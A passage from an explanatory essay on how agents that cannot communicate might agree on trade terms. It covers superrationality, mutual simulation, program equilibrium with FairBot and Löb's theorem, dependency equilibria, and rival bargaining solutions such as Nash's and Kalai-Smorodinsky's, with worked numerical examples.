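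Harsanyi and Schelling disagree less than they appear to. In Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's terms, advice has to treat the players alike only if nothing distinguishes them. In that case, Harsanyi's conclusion holds, provided the players also look for an efficient outcome. Schelling's players have a blackboard that assigns each of them a share by name, so their positions differ even though their payoffs are symmetric. Schelling allowed that an experimenter might be able to remove so much detail from a game that symmetry was the only clue left.

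Agents with no shared culture come closer to playing that stripped-down game than people do. They have no shared surroundings to draw cues from, and one of them won't know most of the customs that might favor an unequal split. If they know that their payoffs are symmetric and know little else about each other, Schelling and Harsanyi would both have them claim half. On Harsanyi's view, A can be confident that B will claim half once it knows that B is rational, but on Schelling's view A also has to judge what B is likely to notice, and it may have very little evidence about that.

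The two views lead to different advice when the agents know of a precedent. Suppose both know of an earlier trade between other civilisations, in which the older one took 80 units and the younger one 20, and suppose A is older than B. On Harsanyi's view, the precedent gives B no reason to accept less than half, while on Schelling's, B should consider whether A will act on it. If A will claim either 80 or 50, B should claim 50 only if it thinks the chance that A will claim 50 is above 40%, and otherwise claim 20.

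## How could agents who only model each other reach the same terms?

A can predict B only through its model of B, and what B does depends on B's model of A. Writers on the subject have proposed four ways to resolve this circularity. The agents could simulate each other, prove theorems about each other's code, choose a policy as if they did not yet know which agent they were, or reason so much alike that their decisions match.

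### Reasoning alike

In 1983, Hofstadter tried superrationality on twenty people (Hofstadter 1985). Each made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which was used in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

Hofstadter compared the decision to working out 507 divided by 13. Nobody chooses the answer, and everyone who divides correctly gets 39. If reasoning leads one person to cooperate, it should lead the others to cooperate too, so only the $57 and $19 outcomes are possible. He thought this would hold even if the others' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes. Someone who first gets 49 and then corrects it to 39 will now expect to find 39 in the envelopes, though their contents haven't changed.

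For this to work, each player must also trust the others to reason this way, trust them to expect the same of everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter's players didn't. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that six or seven people would cooperate and that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. Buresh used his own mind as a model of the others but treated their choices as fixed, and when those choices are fixed, defecting earns more however many people cooperate.

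Similarity can also make agents distrust each other. In a puzzle by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, twenty people each face a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to hold back. A player who wavers slightly should expect the others to waver too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt".

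*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applied superrationality to civilisations across a vast universe, an idea now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. In one of its examples, each of twenty people can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to their own. Everyone gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect. An evidential reasoner should cooperate if doing so raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. With 19 others, each one's probability of cooperating must rise by about 13 percentage points. With a thousand others, a quarter of a point is enough, which is why the size of the universe matters.

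These agents need good reason to think that others approach such decisions as they do, and a rough idea of what those others value, but they don't need to know much about any particular partner. Oesterheld even argues that an agent should help superrational agents who can't help it in return, because its choice is also evidence about what agents who can help it will do.

As in the demand game, though, similar agents settle on half only if "the same decision" means the same number of units. Agents who share the rule "the older agent gets 70" also decide alike, but they split 70/30.

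Agents who can't tell themselves apart can't use such a rule. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can win a prize only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. If they all reason to the same definite answer, either everyone sends one or nobody does. Their best option is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time. Trading partners at least have different goals that distinguish them.

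### Simulating each other

Instead of relying on similarity, A could run a model of B to see what B would do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that the obvious version of this never finishes, because A must simulate B simulating A, who is simulating B, and so on.

One remedy is to give each agent a small chance of acting without simulating the other. Suppose A delivers a 50/50 split outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates B and copies B's terms. B does the same with A. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about twenty levels on average. The agent at the last level delivers 50/50 and each level above copies it, so A and B both deliver 50/50.

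The agents would have delivered just as reliably on 70/30 if both had started with those terms. Suppose instead that A starts with 70/30 in its own favour and B starts with 50/50. Each agent's chain of simulations is then about equally likely to end on A's terms or B's. If their random draws are independent, they settle on the same terms only about half the time. Simulation can pass terms from one agent to the other, but something else has to determine which terms each agent starts with.

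Modeling each other also requires far more knowledge than relying on similarity does, since each agent needs a detailed model of how the other decides. Treutlein adds that an agent in this position can't fully separate predicting from choosing. A's prediction of B's choice may depend on how A has committed to respond to B, which gives both agents a motive to commit early.

### Proving what the other will do

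Agents that can read each other's source code have another way to avoid the endless regress. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program in the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. It never cooperates with a defector, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy's code might be enough to make two copies defect against each other.

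Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection looks equally consistent with their rules. They do so because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S.

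The proof takes a few steps:

1. If the first FairBot's cooperation is provable, the second will find the proof and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
2. So if the statement "both cooperate" is provable, each one's cooperation is provable, and both will cooperate.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 2, because it follows from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore also prove "both cooperate". Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

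FairBots written in different programming languages can also cooperate, because the argument concerns what the programs do, not how their code looks. They can even use somewhat different axioms. Barasz and colleagues note that a program that only checks proofs up to a certain length can cooperate too, if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises that this cooperation is unexploitable and doesn't require checking that the programs are copies of each other.

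FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot, a related program, exploits the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. The game theorist Ken Binmore, who had studied such players in the 1980s, thought that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. But he also considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational, even between programs that can read each other.

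The FairBot argument works equally well for any terms. If A and B will each deliver their side of a 50/50 split if they find a proof that the other will, both deliver. If they look for proofs about a 70/30 split in A's favour, both deliver on that split instead.

Agents with different first choices can fail to agree even if they share a second choice. Suppose A first looks for a proof that B will deliver 70/30 in A's favour, and looks for a proof about 50/50 only if that search fails. B does the same with 70/30 in B's favour. To prove that A will deliver 50/50, B must prove that A's first search will fail. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove that any search of its own proofs will fail, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. Neither agent finds a proof, so both keep everything. They could settle on 50/50 by using stronger axioms for the second search, much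 as PrudentBot does for one of its tests, but only because both had already chosen 50/50 as their fallback.

Distant agents would have a more basic difficulty, since no signal can carry B's code to A. A would have to work out what code B is likely to run, and any proof about B's behavior would be only as certain as that guess.

### Choosing a policy before knowing one's role

An agent could also choose a policy for every position it might have occupied and stick to it after learning which position it is in. Proponents call this approach updateless.

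*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* applies acausal trade to a game in which Adam proposes how to split $100, and both players get nothing if Becky rejects the proposal. If both reason causally, Becky would accept a single cent, so Adam would offer only that. The post's alternative is to choose a commitment before knowing whether you will be Adam or Becky. Two players who both commit to offering a cent as Adam and rejecting anything below $99.99 as Becky get nothing, whereas they get $50 each if both commit to offering $50 and rejecting anything less.

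This is a good argument against making an offer that one would reject oneself, but it doesn't show that half is best. If both players follow the policy "offer $20 and accept $20 or more", each gets $80 in one role and $20 in the other, for an average of $50. Offering and accepting a cent also averages $50.

An equal split is worth more on average than the 80/20 policy if money has diminishing returns. For example, if the value of money is the square root of the amount, an equal split is worth 7.1 and the 80/20 policy averages 6.7. An equal split also does better in the two-region trade, where it gives both agents 14.1, while an agent equally likely to be on either side of a 70/30 deal would average 13.8. But taking this average means putting A's and B's gains on one scale and giving both roles equal weight, which agents with different goals might not agree to do.

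A comment on the post objects that being updateless isn't enough. If Adam were a simple machine that always offered 5%, Becky should plan to accept 5%. Her refusal makes sense only if Adam's offer depends on what she would do. If a single algorithm controls both players, the result depends on what that algorithm values, and it could well prefer 80/20. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes a similar point about agents in general. Choosing a policy this way makes good use of existing coordination, but it doesn't help strangers establish any.

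Another comment suggests a less rigid policy for partners whose ideas of fairness differ. Becky could accept an offer of $40 slightly less than 83% of the time and $20 slightly less than 62.5%. Adam would then expect just under $50 from either offer, so he does best to offer half. If he sincerely believes that $40 is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six. But Becky could use the same method with different probabilities to make $70 Adam's best offer.

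### Evidence without influence

A causal decision theorist can accept program equilibrium when the players read each other's code, because A's choice of program then affects what B does. But if the agents are merely similar, a causal decision theorist would say that A's decision is only evidence about B, and that favorable evidence about B is no reason for A to give up 50 units.

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, developed a version of equilibrium for choices that are evidence about each other. In a Nash equilibrium, the ordinary kind, each player takes the other's choice as given. In a dependency equilibrium, the players start from a joint probability distribution over their choices. If p(b|a) is the probability that B chooses b given that A chooses a, and u(a, b) is A's payoff, then every choice a that A might make must satisfy

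Σ p(b|a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b|a′) u(a′, b)

for every alternative a′, where the sums run over B's choices. B's choices must satisfy the same condition for B's payoffs.

In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that both cooperate and a 1% chance that both defect. Player A then expects 2 given that A cooperates and 1 given that A defects, so cooperating is better. This remains true as the 1% shrinks towards zero, which makes mutual cooperation with certainty a dependency equilibrium. Spohn defines the equilibrium using limits because a conditional probability is undefined when the choice it is conditioned on has zero probability.

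Spohn admitted that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", and that he had set the idea aside for years. He replies that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause. If something in the players' situation shapes both their decisions, each decision can be evidence about the other without causing it. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* argues that even causal decision theorists should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, where an accurate predictor has put money in that box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller prize behind.

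The common cause is harder to identify for agents who have never had any contact. Treutlein suggests that their similarity could count as an abstract common cause, or that the dependence between them could be logical and need no common cause. A causal reasoner can reject both suggestions, since neither gives A influence over B.

Another reply, from Oesterheld, is that causal reasoners would modify themselves to behave like non-causal reasoners in some Newcomb-like problems. They have an obvious motive to do so if a predictor will later examine them and reward the change. But no signal can reach B, so B will never examine A, and A has no comparable motive to change for B's sake.

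A causal reasoner who is unsure of their theory might still cooperate. Treutlein mentions the argument that any credence in evidential decision theory could be enough if the stakes are large. Suppose the players in the donation game are exact copies, and one of them weights each theory's verdict by their credence in it. With 19 others, that player should cooperate if their credence in evidential decision theory is above about 13%, and with a thousand others, 0.25% is enough. This assumes that a dollar counts equally under both theories, which a causal reasoner may also dispute.

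### Why the terms remain open

Correlated choices can explain why each agent would carry out its side of a deal, but they leave many deals possible. Spohn showed that in a two-player game, any pair of definite choices is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extended this to many players who are uncertain about each other. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, and Barasz and colleagues cite other folk theorems for program equilibrium.

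The two-region trade shows how the proof works. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to keep everything, which is worth 10 to each. Under the 70/30 deal in A's favour, B might believe that A will deliver if B does and keep everything otherwise. Delivering is then worth 11.0 to B, and no other choice is worth more than 10. If A has the matching belief about B, A's best choice is also to deliver, which is worth 16.7 to A.

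The same reasoning supports 50/50, 30/70 and every other split that leaves both agents with at least 10. It also supports wasteful deals. If each agent hands over just five units, both get 12.0, and they may keep to that deal if each believes the other would respond to any change by keeping everything.

Dependency equilibria can be even worse. Spohn analysed a game with the same structure as Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle. In one dependency equilibrium, the players never match. Each gets nothing whichever option they choose, so neither has a reason to prefer either option.

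Each of these outcomes depends on what each agent believes the other would do if it chose differently. The folk theorem shows that suitable beliefs exist for every mutually beneficial deal, but not how two strangers would come to share them. Treutlein considers it too restrictive to assume shared beliefs unless something like repeated contact or mutual simulation produces them. If the agents' choices are independent, only the Nash equilibria remain.

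Similarity between agents does not clearly fill this gap. Spohn considered the argument that agents in the same situation could expect each other to act alike, and found it too quick even for the prisoner's dilemma, since the players would also act alike if both defected. He also found it hard to apply when the players' situations differ, as they usually do in a trade.

Agents who only model each other need a focal point to reach the same terms. Treutlein thinks a bargaining solution supported by plausible axioms, such as Nash's, could serve as one. He argues that if humans adopted a simple solution, other agents like them would plausibly do so too. The solution would then help an agent work out what its own choice is evidence for.

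### What a mismatch costs

In the two-region trade, clashing terms cost little if both agents deliver anyway, and everything if each delivers only on its own terms. The table sets those outcomes beside a case in which only A keeps more than half:

| What the agents do | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both deliver 50/50 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| A keeps 70 units at home and B keeps 50 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
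| Both keep 70 units at home and hand over 30 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Each insists on 70/30 in its own favour, so neither delivers | 10 | 10 |

The agents still get about 93% of the possible gain in the third row, but they get none of it in the last row, even though they want exactly the same terms there.

An agent can insist on its terms only if it can predict the other agent's terms. Simulation and proofs would make this possible, and they would also protect an agent from handing over units to a partner who keeps everything. Agents who know only that they reason alike can't check each other's terms. They may therefore have the smaller loss in the third row, but they have less protection if the other agent turns out to be different. Knowing more about a partner can thus make delivery safer but increase the loss from disagreement.

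Flexible policies fall between these extremes. An agent could deliver with a lower probability when the other asks for more than half, as Becky does in the ultimatum game. A small disagreement would then only sometimes prevent a trade.

### Doubting that the partner is there

When A and B each thought the other only 50% likely to exist, their expected gain fell from 4.1 to 1.2. If that probability is q, then in the best symmetric deal each agent hands over 100q²/(1 + q²) units, and the expected gain over no trade is 10(√(1 + q²) − 1). When q is small, the gain is about 5q², so halving q cuts it to roughly a quarter.

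Armstrong called this a "double decrease". The partner is less likely to exist, and each agent also hands over less because it is less likely to get anything back.

To compare square-root with logarithmic returns, Treutlein considers a universe with many agents of two kinds, each of which thinks its own kind may be more common. His formulas give the following gains, as a percentage of what the agents would get without trade:

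| Returns to resources | Other kind 50% likely | 25% likely | 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 41% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Logarithmic, 100 units each | 70% | 17% | 3.3% |
| Logarithmic, a billion units each | 93% | 30% | 9.4% |

Each percentage is the probability that a given agent is of the other kind. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, a tenth of the resources is worth almost 90% as much as all of them. An agent can therefore give the other kind a great deal while losing little value itself, even if it thinks that kind is rare.

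Doubts about whether the other agents reason in a similar way reduce the gains in much the same way. Treutlein's model leaves out uncertainty about which bargaining solution the others will choose, but the two-region trade gives a rough idea of how much this uncertainty reduces the gains. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B exists, an 80% chance that B reasons like A if it exists, and an 80% chance that B then settles on the same terms. B has the same doubts about A, and neither can check the other's terms before delivering. If all three conditions must hold for A to get anything from B, A has a 51% chance of getting something, and the expected gain is about 1.2. If both agents were certain of the terms, the expected gain would be about 1.9.

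## What counts as equal when the agents want different things?

So far A and B have valued resources in the same way. Now suppose they must divide 100 units, as in the demand game, and both get nothing if they disagree. A values x units at x, while B values y units at √y. Every unit is worth the same to A, but B's first unit is worth 1 and its hundredth adds only about 0.05.

Giving each agent the same number of units is only one way to treat them equally. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the bargaining solutions that economists have proposed, which are rules for picking one outcome from the possible deals and the disagreement point. Nash's is the best known. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rival. The rules give very different answers here:

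| Rule | What it does | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | Gives each the same number of units | 50 | 50 |
| Nash | Maximises the product of the two gains | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Egalitarian | Gives each the same gain in utility | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of the utilities | 99.75 | 0.25 |

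Even the utilitarian rule has some claim to treat the agents equally, since it counts a unit of utility the same whoever receives it.

If A claims its share under Nash's solution and B claims half the units, the claims total 116.7 and both get nothing, even though each was trying to claim only a fair share. If they swap rules, A claims 50, B claims 33.3, and 16.7 units go unclaimed. With any two rules in the table, the claims total too much one way round and too little the other. If each agent picked one of the five rules at random, they would match one time in five and get nothing two times in five.

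### Why utilities have no common unit

B's utility function describes how B would choose between gambles. B is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 units or nothing, because √25 is half of √100. A would want 50 units to give up the same coin toss. If we multiply all of B's utilities by ten, 25 units have a utility of 50 and 100 units have a utility of 100, but B makes the same choices. As Nash pointed out, if u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a.

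The scales √y and 10√y therefore represent B's preferences equally well. But switching from √y to 10√y changes A's share from 9.5 to 61.8 under the egalitarian rule, and from 99.75 to 75 under the utilitarian rule. The other three rules give the same shares on either scale. A stranger who wanted to equalise utility would have no reason to choose √y over 10√y, and so no reason to arrive at 9.5.

One remedy is to set each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Kıbrıs does this in an example where the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. One side's utility is linear and the other's is a square root, as with A and B. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules then both give the linear side 0.62, while Nash's solution gives it 0.67. But both agents would also have to assume this scale.

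In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money and barter their possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales Nash used, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The difference doesn't show that Bill got the better deal, because doubling Jack's numbers would raise his gain to 10 without changing anything he wants. If they could also pay each other, and each valued money at a constant rate, Nash's solution would give them the same profit in money.

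Splitting resources equally avoids comparing utilities, but it needs a common unit of resources. If A and B are dividing stars, A may care about their mass and B about how long they will burn. Half the stars may have neither half the total mass nor half the total burning time.

### What each rule assumes

Nash derived his solution from four axioms:

1. Efficiency: no other deal is better for one player without being worse for the other.
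2. Symmetry: if the possible payoffs and the disagreement point stay the same when the players swap places, both get the same payoff.
3. Scale invariance: rescaling either player's utility doesn't change the deal.
4. Contraction independence: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the players still choose it.

Only one rule satisfies all four, and it maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. For A and B, the product is x√(100 − x). At 50/50, moving one unit from B to A raises A's gain by 2% and lowers B's by 1%, so the product increases. At 66.7/33.3, both changes are about 1.5%, so the product is at its maximum.

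The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that A and B each get 1 at 66.7/33.3. On this scale, no division gives them a total above 2 (at 50/50, for example, A gets 0.75 and B gets 1.22). If they could reach every pair of utilities with a total of 2 or less, this larger problem would be symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency would give each of them 1. Removing the imaginary deals leaves 66.7/33.3 available, so by the fourth axiom they still choose it.

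Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the fourth axiom and replaced it with monotonicity, which requires that a player not end up with less when new deals become possible and the other player's maximum stays the same. In their solution, each player gets the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 100 and B at most 10, and a 61.8/38.2 split gives each 61.8% of its maximum.

Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose two players can have utilities of 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 75 each, or use a lottery to choose among these. Nash's solution gives each player 75. If a new deal becomes available that gives 100 to player 1 and 70 to player 2, Nash's solution switches to it. Player 2 then gets 5 less, even though the most player 2 could get for any given utility of player 1 is at least as high as before. With the new deal available, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each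 player 76.9.

Whether the next case supports Nash's axiom depends on one's view of fairness. Suppose A has no use for more than 66.7 units. Nash's solution doesn't change, so A gets everything it can use while B gets only a third. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A's share falls to 48.1. A defender of Nash would reply that A was never going to get more than 66.7, so being unable to use more should make no difference.

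The egalitarian rule satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, in which no agent loses when more deals become possible. But it is not scale invariant, so both agents need to know how to compare their utilities. The utilitarian rule is not scale invariant either. It also doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so it can leave an agent worse off than without a deal.

All five rules give a 50/50 split if A and B both value any number of units at its square root. The problem arises only when the agents' positions differ, and a stranger's values could differ from one's own in many ways.

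### Could Nash's solution be a focal point?

Treutlein thinks similar agents may find the same rule if they look for a simple one with plausible axioms. Economists have already found a solution, which he takes as some evidence that others will too.

Several lines of reasoning lead to Nash's solution. One replaces the fourth axiom with a condition for larger groups. If some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, those who renegotiate should reach the same result as before. Another is a model of haggling in which players take turns making offers and each rejection carries some risk that talks break down. As that risk shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

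Nash's smoothed demand game gives the same answer. A's best claim still satisfies h + xh′ = 0, where h is the chance that the claims succeed. B now maximises √y·h, so its best claim satisfies h + 2yh′ = 0. Together these give x = 2y, or 66.7 and 33.3 when the total is 100. B is more averse to risk than A, so it claims less to raise the chance that the claims succeed.

Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme in which the players choose rules instead of shares. If their rules conflict, neither player can get more than its own rule gave it, and they apply the rules again to the remaining deals. Suppose A names Nash's rule and B names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A asks for 66.7 and B for 38.2. In the next round A still asks for 66.7, but B's rule now gives it only 35.6, then 34.4, falling towards 33.3. B gains nothing by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and van Damme proved that for a large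 class of rules, both players naming Nash's is the only equilibrium. The ordinary demand game, though, ends after one round even if the demands conflict.

Treutlein is less impressed by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He finds its axioms for more than two players contrived, and his literature searches turned up over ten times as many papers on Nash's solution. He concedes that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain some of the difference. He also says his argument that agents will converge on the same axioms is informal. It rests on a judgement of psychological plausibility, not an equilibrium analysis.

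The history of economics offers a rough test. In Nash's favour, Harsanyi showed in 1956 that Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 theory of bargaining leads to the same solution. But Kıbrıs traces the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule back to work that Howard Raiffa published in 1953, three years after Nash's paper, and describes several other rules. Economists who read the same journals did not settle on one answer. They weren't trying to match, however, and a theorist has more to gain from a new solution than from repeating an old one. If they had been trying to match, I would expect most of them to choose Nash's solution.

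Equal resources is an even simpler rule, and agents can think of it without a theorem. Suppose each agent is unsure whether the other will follow Nash or claim half the units. A should claim 66.7 instead of 50 only if it is more than 75% sure that B will claim 33.3. B should claim 50 instead of 33.3 only if it is more than 82% sure that A will claim 50. If neither is that confident, A claims 50, B claims 33.3, and 16.7 units go to waste. Experimenters have created a similar conflict by giving people two standards of equality at once, and artificial agents trained on different ideas of fairness can face it too.

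Nash's solution also requires the agents to know the shape of each other's utility functions. Suppose both follow Nash, but A thinks B values y units at y^0.5 when B really values them at y^0.6. A claims 66.7 and B claims 37.5, so their claims total 104.2, which exceeds the 100 units available, and both get nothing. Treutlein notes that Nash's solution changes only slightly when the estimates change slightly. That is reassuring if a small mismatch causes only a small loss, as in the two-region trade when both agents deliver anyway, but not in the demand game.

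Agents who don't know each other's utility functions may still end up at an equal split. If each assumes that the other's utility function is shaped like its own, both claim 50, and the claims are compatible even though both assumptions are wrong. Kıbrıs reports a related result for bargainers who describe their own utility functions to each other. Each gains by appearing less risk-averse. B, for example, would get 50 instead of 33.3 if it could pass for an agent like A. When they are dividing a single good and both understate their risk aversion as much as they can, Nash's solution gives them equal shares.

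Agents who agree on Nash's solution may still have to coordinate their actions. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two players can produce any pair of payoffs that adds up to 1, and Nash's solution gives each player a total of 1. They can reach it if both produce 0.5 for each player, or if each produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other. But if player 1 takes the second approach and player 2 the first, player 2 gets −0.5, which is worse than its disagreement payoff of 0. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, and suggests the symmetric 0.5 as a focal point when they arise.

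### Putting utilities on the same scale

Oesterheld argued instead that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utilities. One way to choose the weights is to rescale the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein cites an argument by the philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord that this gives everyone equal voting power, meaning that each is equally likely to change which option wins.

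In the 100-unit example, this method gives A 62.5 units if we treat every division as equally likely when measuring the variance. If we measure it using only the divisions that give A 0, 50 or 100 units, A gets 76.4. So the agents would have to agree on a list of outcomes before they could agree on a scale.

Treutlein's main objection is that variance normalisation can make an agent worse off than having no deal. In his example, two players each get 0 if both pursue their own interests. Player 1 can instead give up 1 unit of utility to raise player 2's by 3. Player 2's only alternative lowers player 2's utility by 1 and player 1's by 3. The two utility functions have the same variance across the four outcomes, so the method maximises their sum. Player 1 therefore has to make the sacrifice and ends up with −1, while player 2 gets 3.

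No deal in this game benefits both players, so a defender of the method could restrict it to deals that leave nobody worse off. Another defence is that player 1 might expect to gain from other trades. Treutlein replies that even an agent that knows very little will have some beliefs about its prospects, and will refuse a compromise it expects to lose from. Nash's solution rules out such compromises because it considers only deals that give each player at least its disagreement payoff.

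### What would each agent have without a deal?

To calculate the gains from a deal, both agents need to use the same disagreement point, which is what each would have without a deal. If A would have 20 units, Nash's solution gives it 73.3 units instead of 66.7. If B would have the 20 units instead, A gets only 44.4. The second change is larger because B values its first 20 units almost half as much as all 100.

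An equal split of resources is also ambiguous if A has 20 units to fall back on. The agents could split all 100 units evenly, or A could keep its 20 and they could split the other 80 evenly, which would give A 60 and B 40.

For distant agents, the natural disagreement point is what they would get if each pursued its own ends. But Nash also considered players who choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's games, each player would get 3 by pursuing its own interests, and Nash's solution based on that point gives them 4 each. If the players choose their fallbacks strategically, player 2 gets 4.75 and player 1 gets only 2.5, which is less than if neither had bargained. Treutlein thinks it plausible that threats matter less between agents who can't communicate than in ordinary bargaining.

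### Should power or numbers count?

Agents of unequal strength may not accept equal treatment. *The Hour I First Believed* describes two hypothetical AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. The paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Instead of fighting, they merge into a single AI that pursues the two goals in a 60-40 mix.

Even "60-40" can mean several things. The merged AI could devote 60 of every 100 units to paperclips, or it could maximise 0.6 times the value of the paperclips plus 0.4 times the value of the thumbtacks. Under the second reading, it would devote about 69 units to paperclips if both goals have square-root returns. If returns are constant and both items cost the same to make, it would make only paperclips.

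Nash's solution can also account for unequal bargaining power by giving more weight to one player's gain in the product. According to Kıbrıs, these weighted versions satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. With weights of 60% for A and 40% for B, A's share of the 100 units rises from 66.7 to 75. With the weights reversed, it falls to 57.1.

The same essay offers an updateless reason to give weaker agents more weight than their strength would get them: a strong agent might have turned out weak. It suggests that agents who reason this way would maximise the total utility of everyone who joins the pact. But adding up utilities requires a common scale, which they lack, and an agent that already knows it is strong may see no reason to insure itself against having been weak.

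It is also unclear who or what should receive an equal share. Suppose one civilisation controls 60 units of resources and wants paperclips, while two others control 20 units each and want to protect sentient beings. Paperclips get a third of the resources if each civilisation gets an equal share, half if each value system does, and 60% if shares follow contributions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay on evidential cooperation, proposes that agents should ideally follow a compromise that reflects how values are distributed among all the cooperators. Common values would then count for more, but each agent would have to estimate how common each value is.

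When the split depends on the number of agents, each agent has a reason to divide into several. Suppose B becomes two agents with the same values, so that any unit devoted to B's ends benefits both. The product in Nash's solution becomes x·√y·√y, or xy, and A's share falls from 66.7 to 50. If only A divides, its share rises to 80. If both divide, A's share is 66.7 again. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A's share is 61.8 in all of these cases.

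In Treutlein's example, three players have a surplus to share and two of them have the same goal. Nash's solution devotes two-thirds of the surplus to the shared goal, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution devotes only half, as if the two players were one. Treutlein counts this in favour of Nash's solution, because he thinks two players should count as two. That seems reasonable for two civilisations that arose separately, but much less so for an agent and the copy it has just made of itself.

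Counting value systems instead requires deciding when two sets of values are different. If B's two successors want units for different purposes, and each values n units at √n, both rules give A 50 units and the successors 25 each. A small difference in values could therefore reduce A's share by almost 12 units under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Counting contributions removes any advantage from dividing, since B's two halves together contribute only what B did, but it favours agents that were already rich.

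### When some agents could do better without the others

With three or more agents, a deal that benefits everyone can still fail because some of them would do better in a smaller group. A deal is coalitionally stable if no group can make all its members better off by leaving and cooperating among themselves.

In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each if each pursues only its own goals. Players 1 and 2 are good at helping each other and player 3, but player 3 can do little for them. Under Nash's solution, players 1 and 2 get 4.33 each and player 3 gets 5.67. Players 1 and 2 would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other, so they have good reason to leave player 3 out. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, since it also gives player 3 the largest gain. There is a stable deal in which players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 3, the same as it would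 get without cooperation.

Sometimes no stable deal gives everyone at least what they would have had without cooperation. Suppose player 3 benefits when players 1 and 2 pursue their separate goals. If nobody cooperates, the three get 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 work together on a goal they share, they get 8 each, but player 3 falls to 5. If all three cooperate, they could get 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone than no cooperation, but players 1 and 2 would prefer to work without player 3 and get 8 each.

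Treutlein concludes that 15 may be the wrong disagreement payoff for player 3, because it assumes that the other two never cooperate. He proposes using what each player could secure if the others cooperated without that player, and suggests that this would make the solution stable. In this game, each player's disagreement payoff would then be 5, and Nash's solution would be 7, 7 and 11. Players 1 and 2 could still get 8 each by leaving, so the proposal weakens their incentive to leave but doesn't remove it.

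Agents who can't communicate would also have to work out separately which group they belong to. If player 1 expects a deal among all three while player 2 expects a deal between two, they will act on different terms even if both use Nash's solution.

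## Do people who cannot talk split equally?

Schelling put the demand game to 40 people, who each claimed a share of $100 without communicating. Thirty-six claimed $50, one claimed $49 and another claimed $49.99, so a claim of $50 would have succeeded against at least 38 of the 40 answers. A claim one cent higher would have failed against at least 36.

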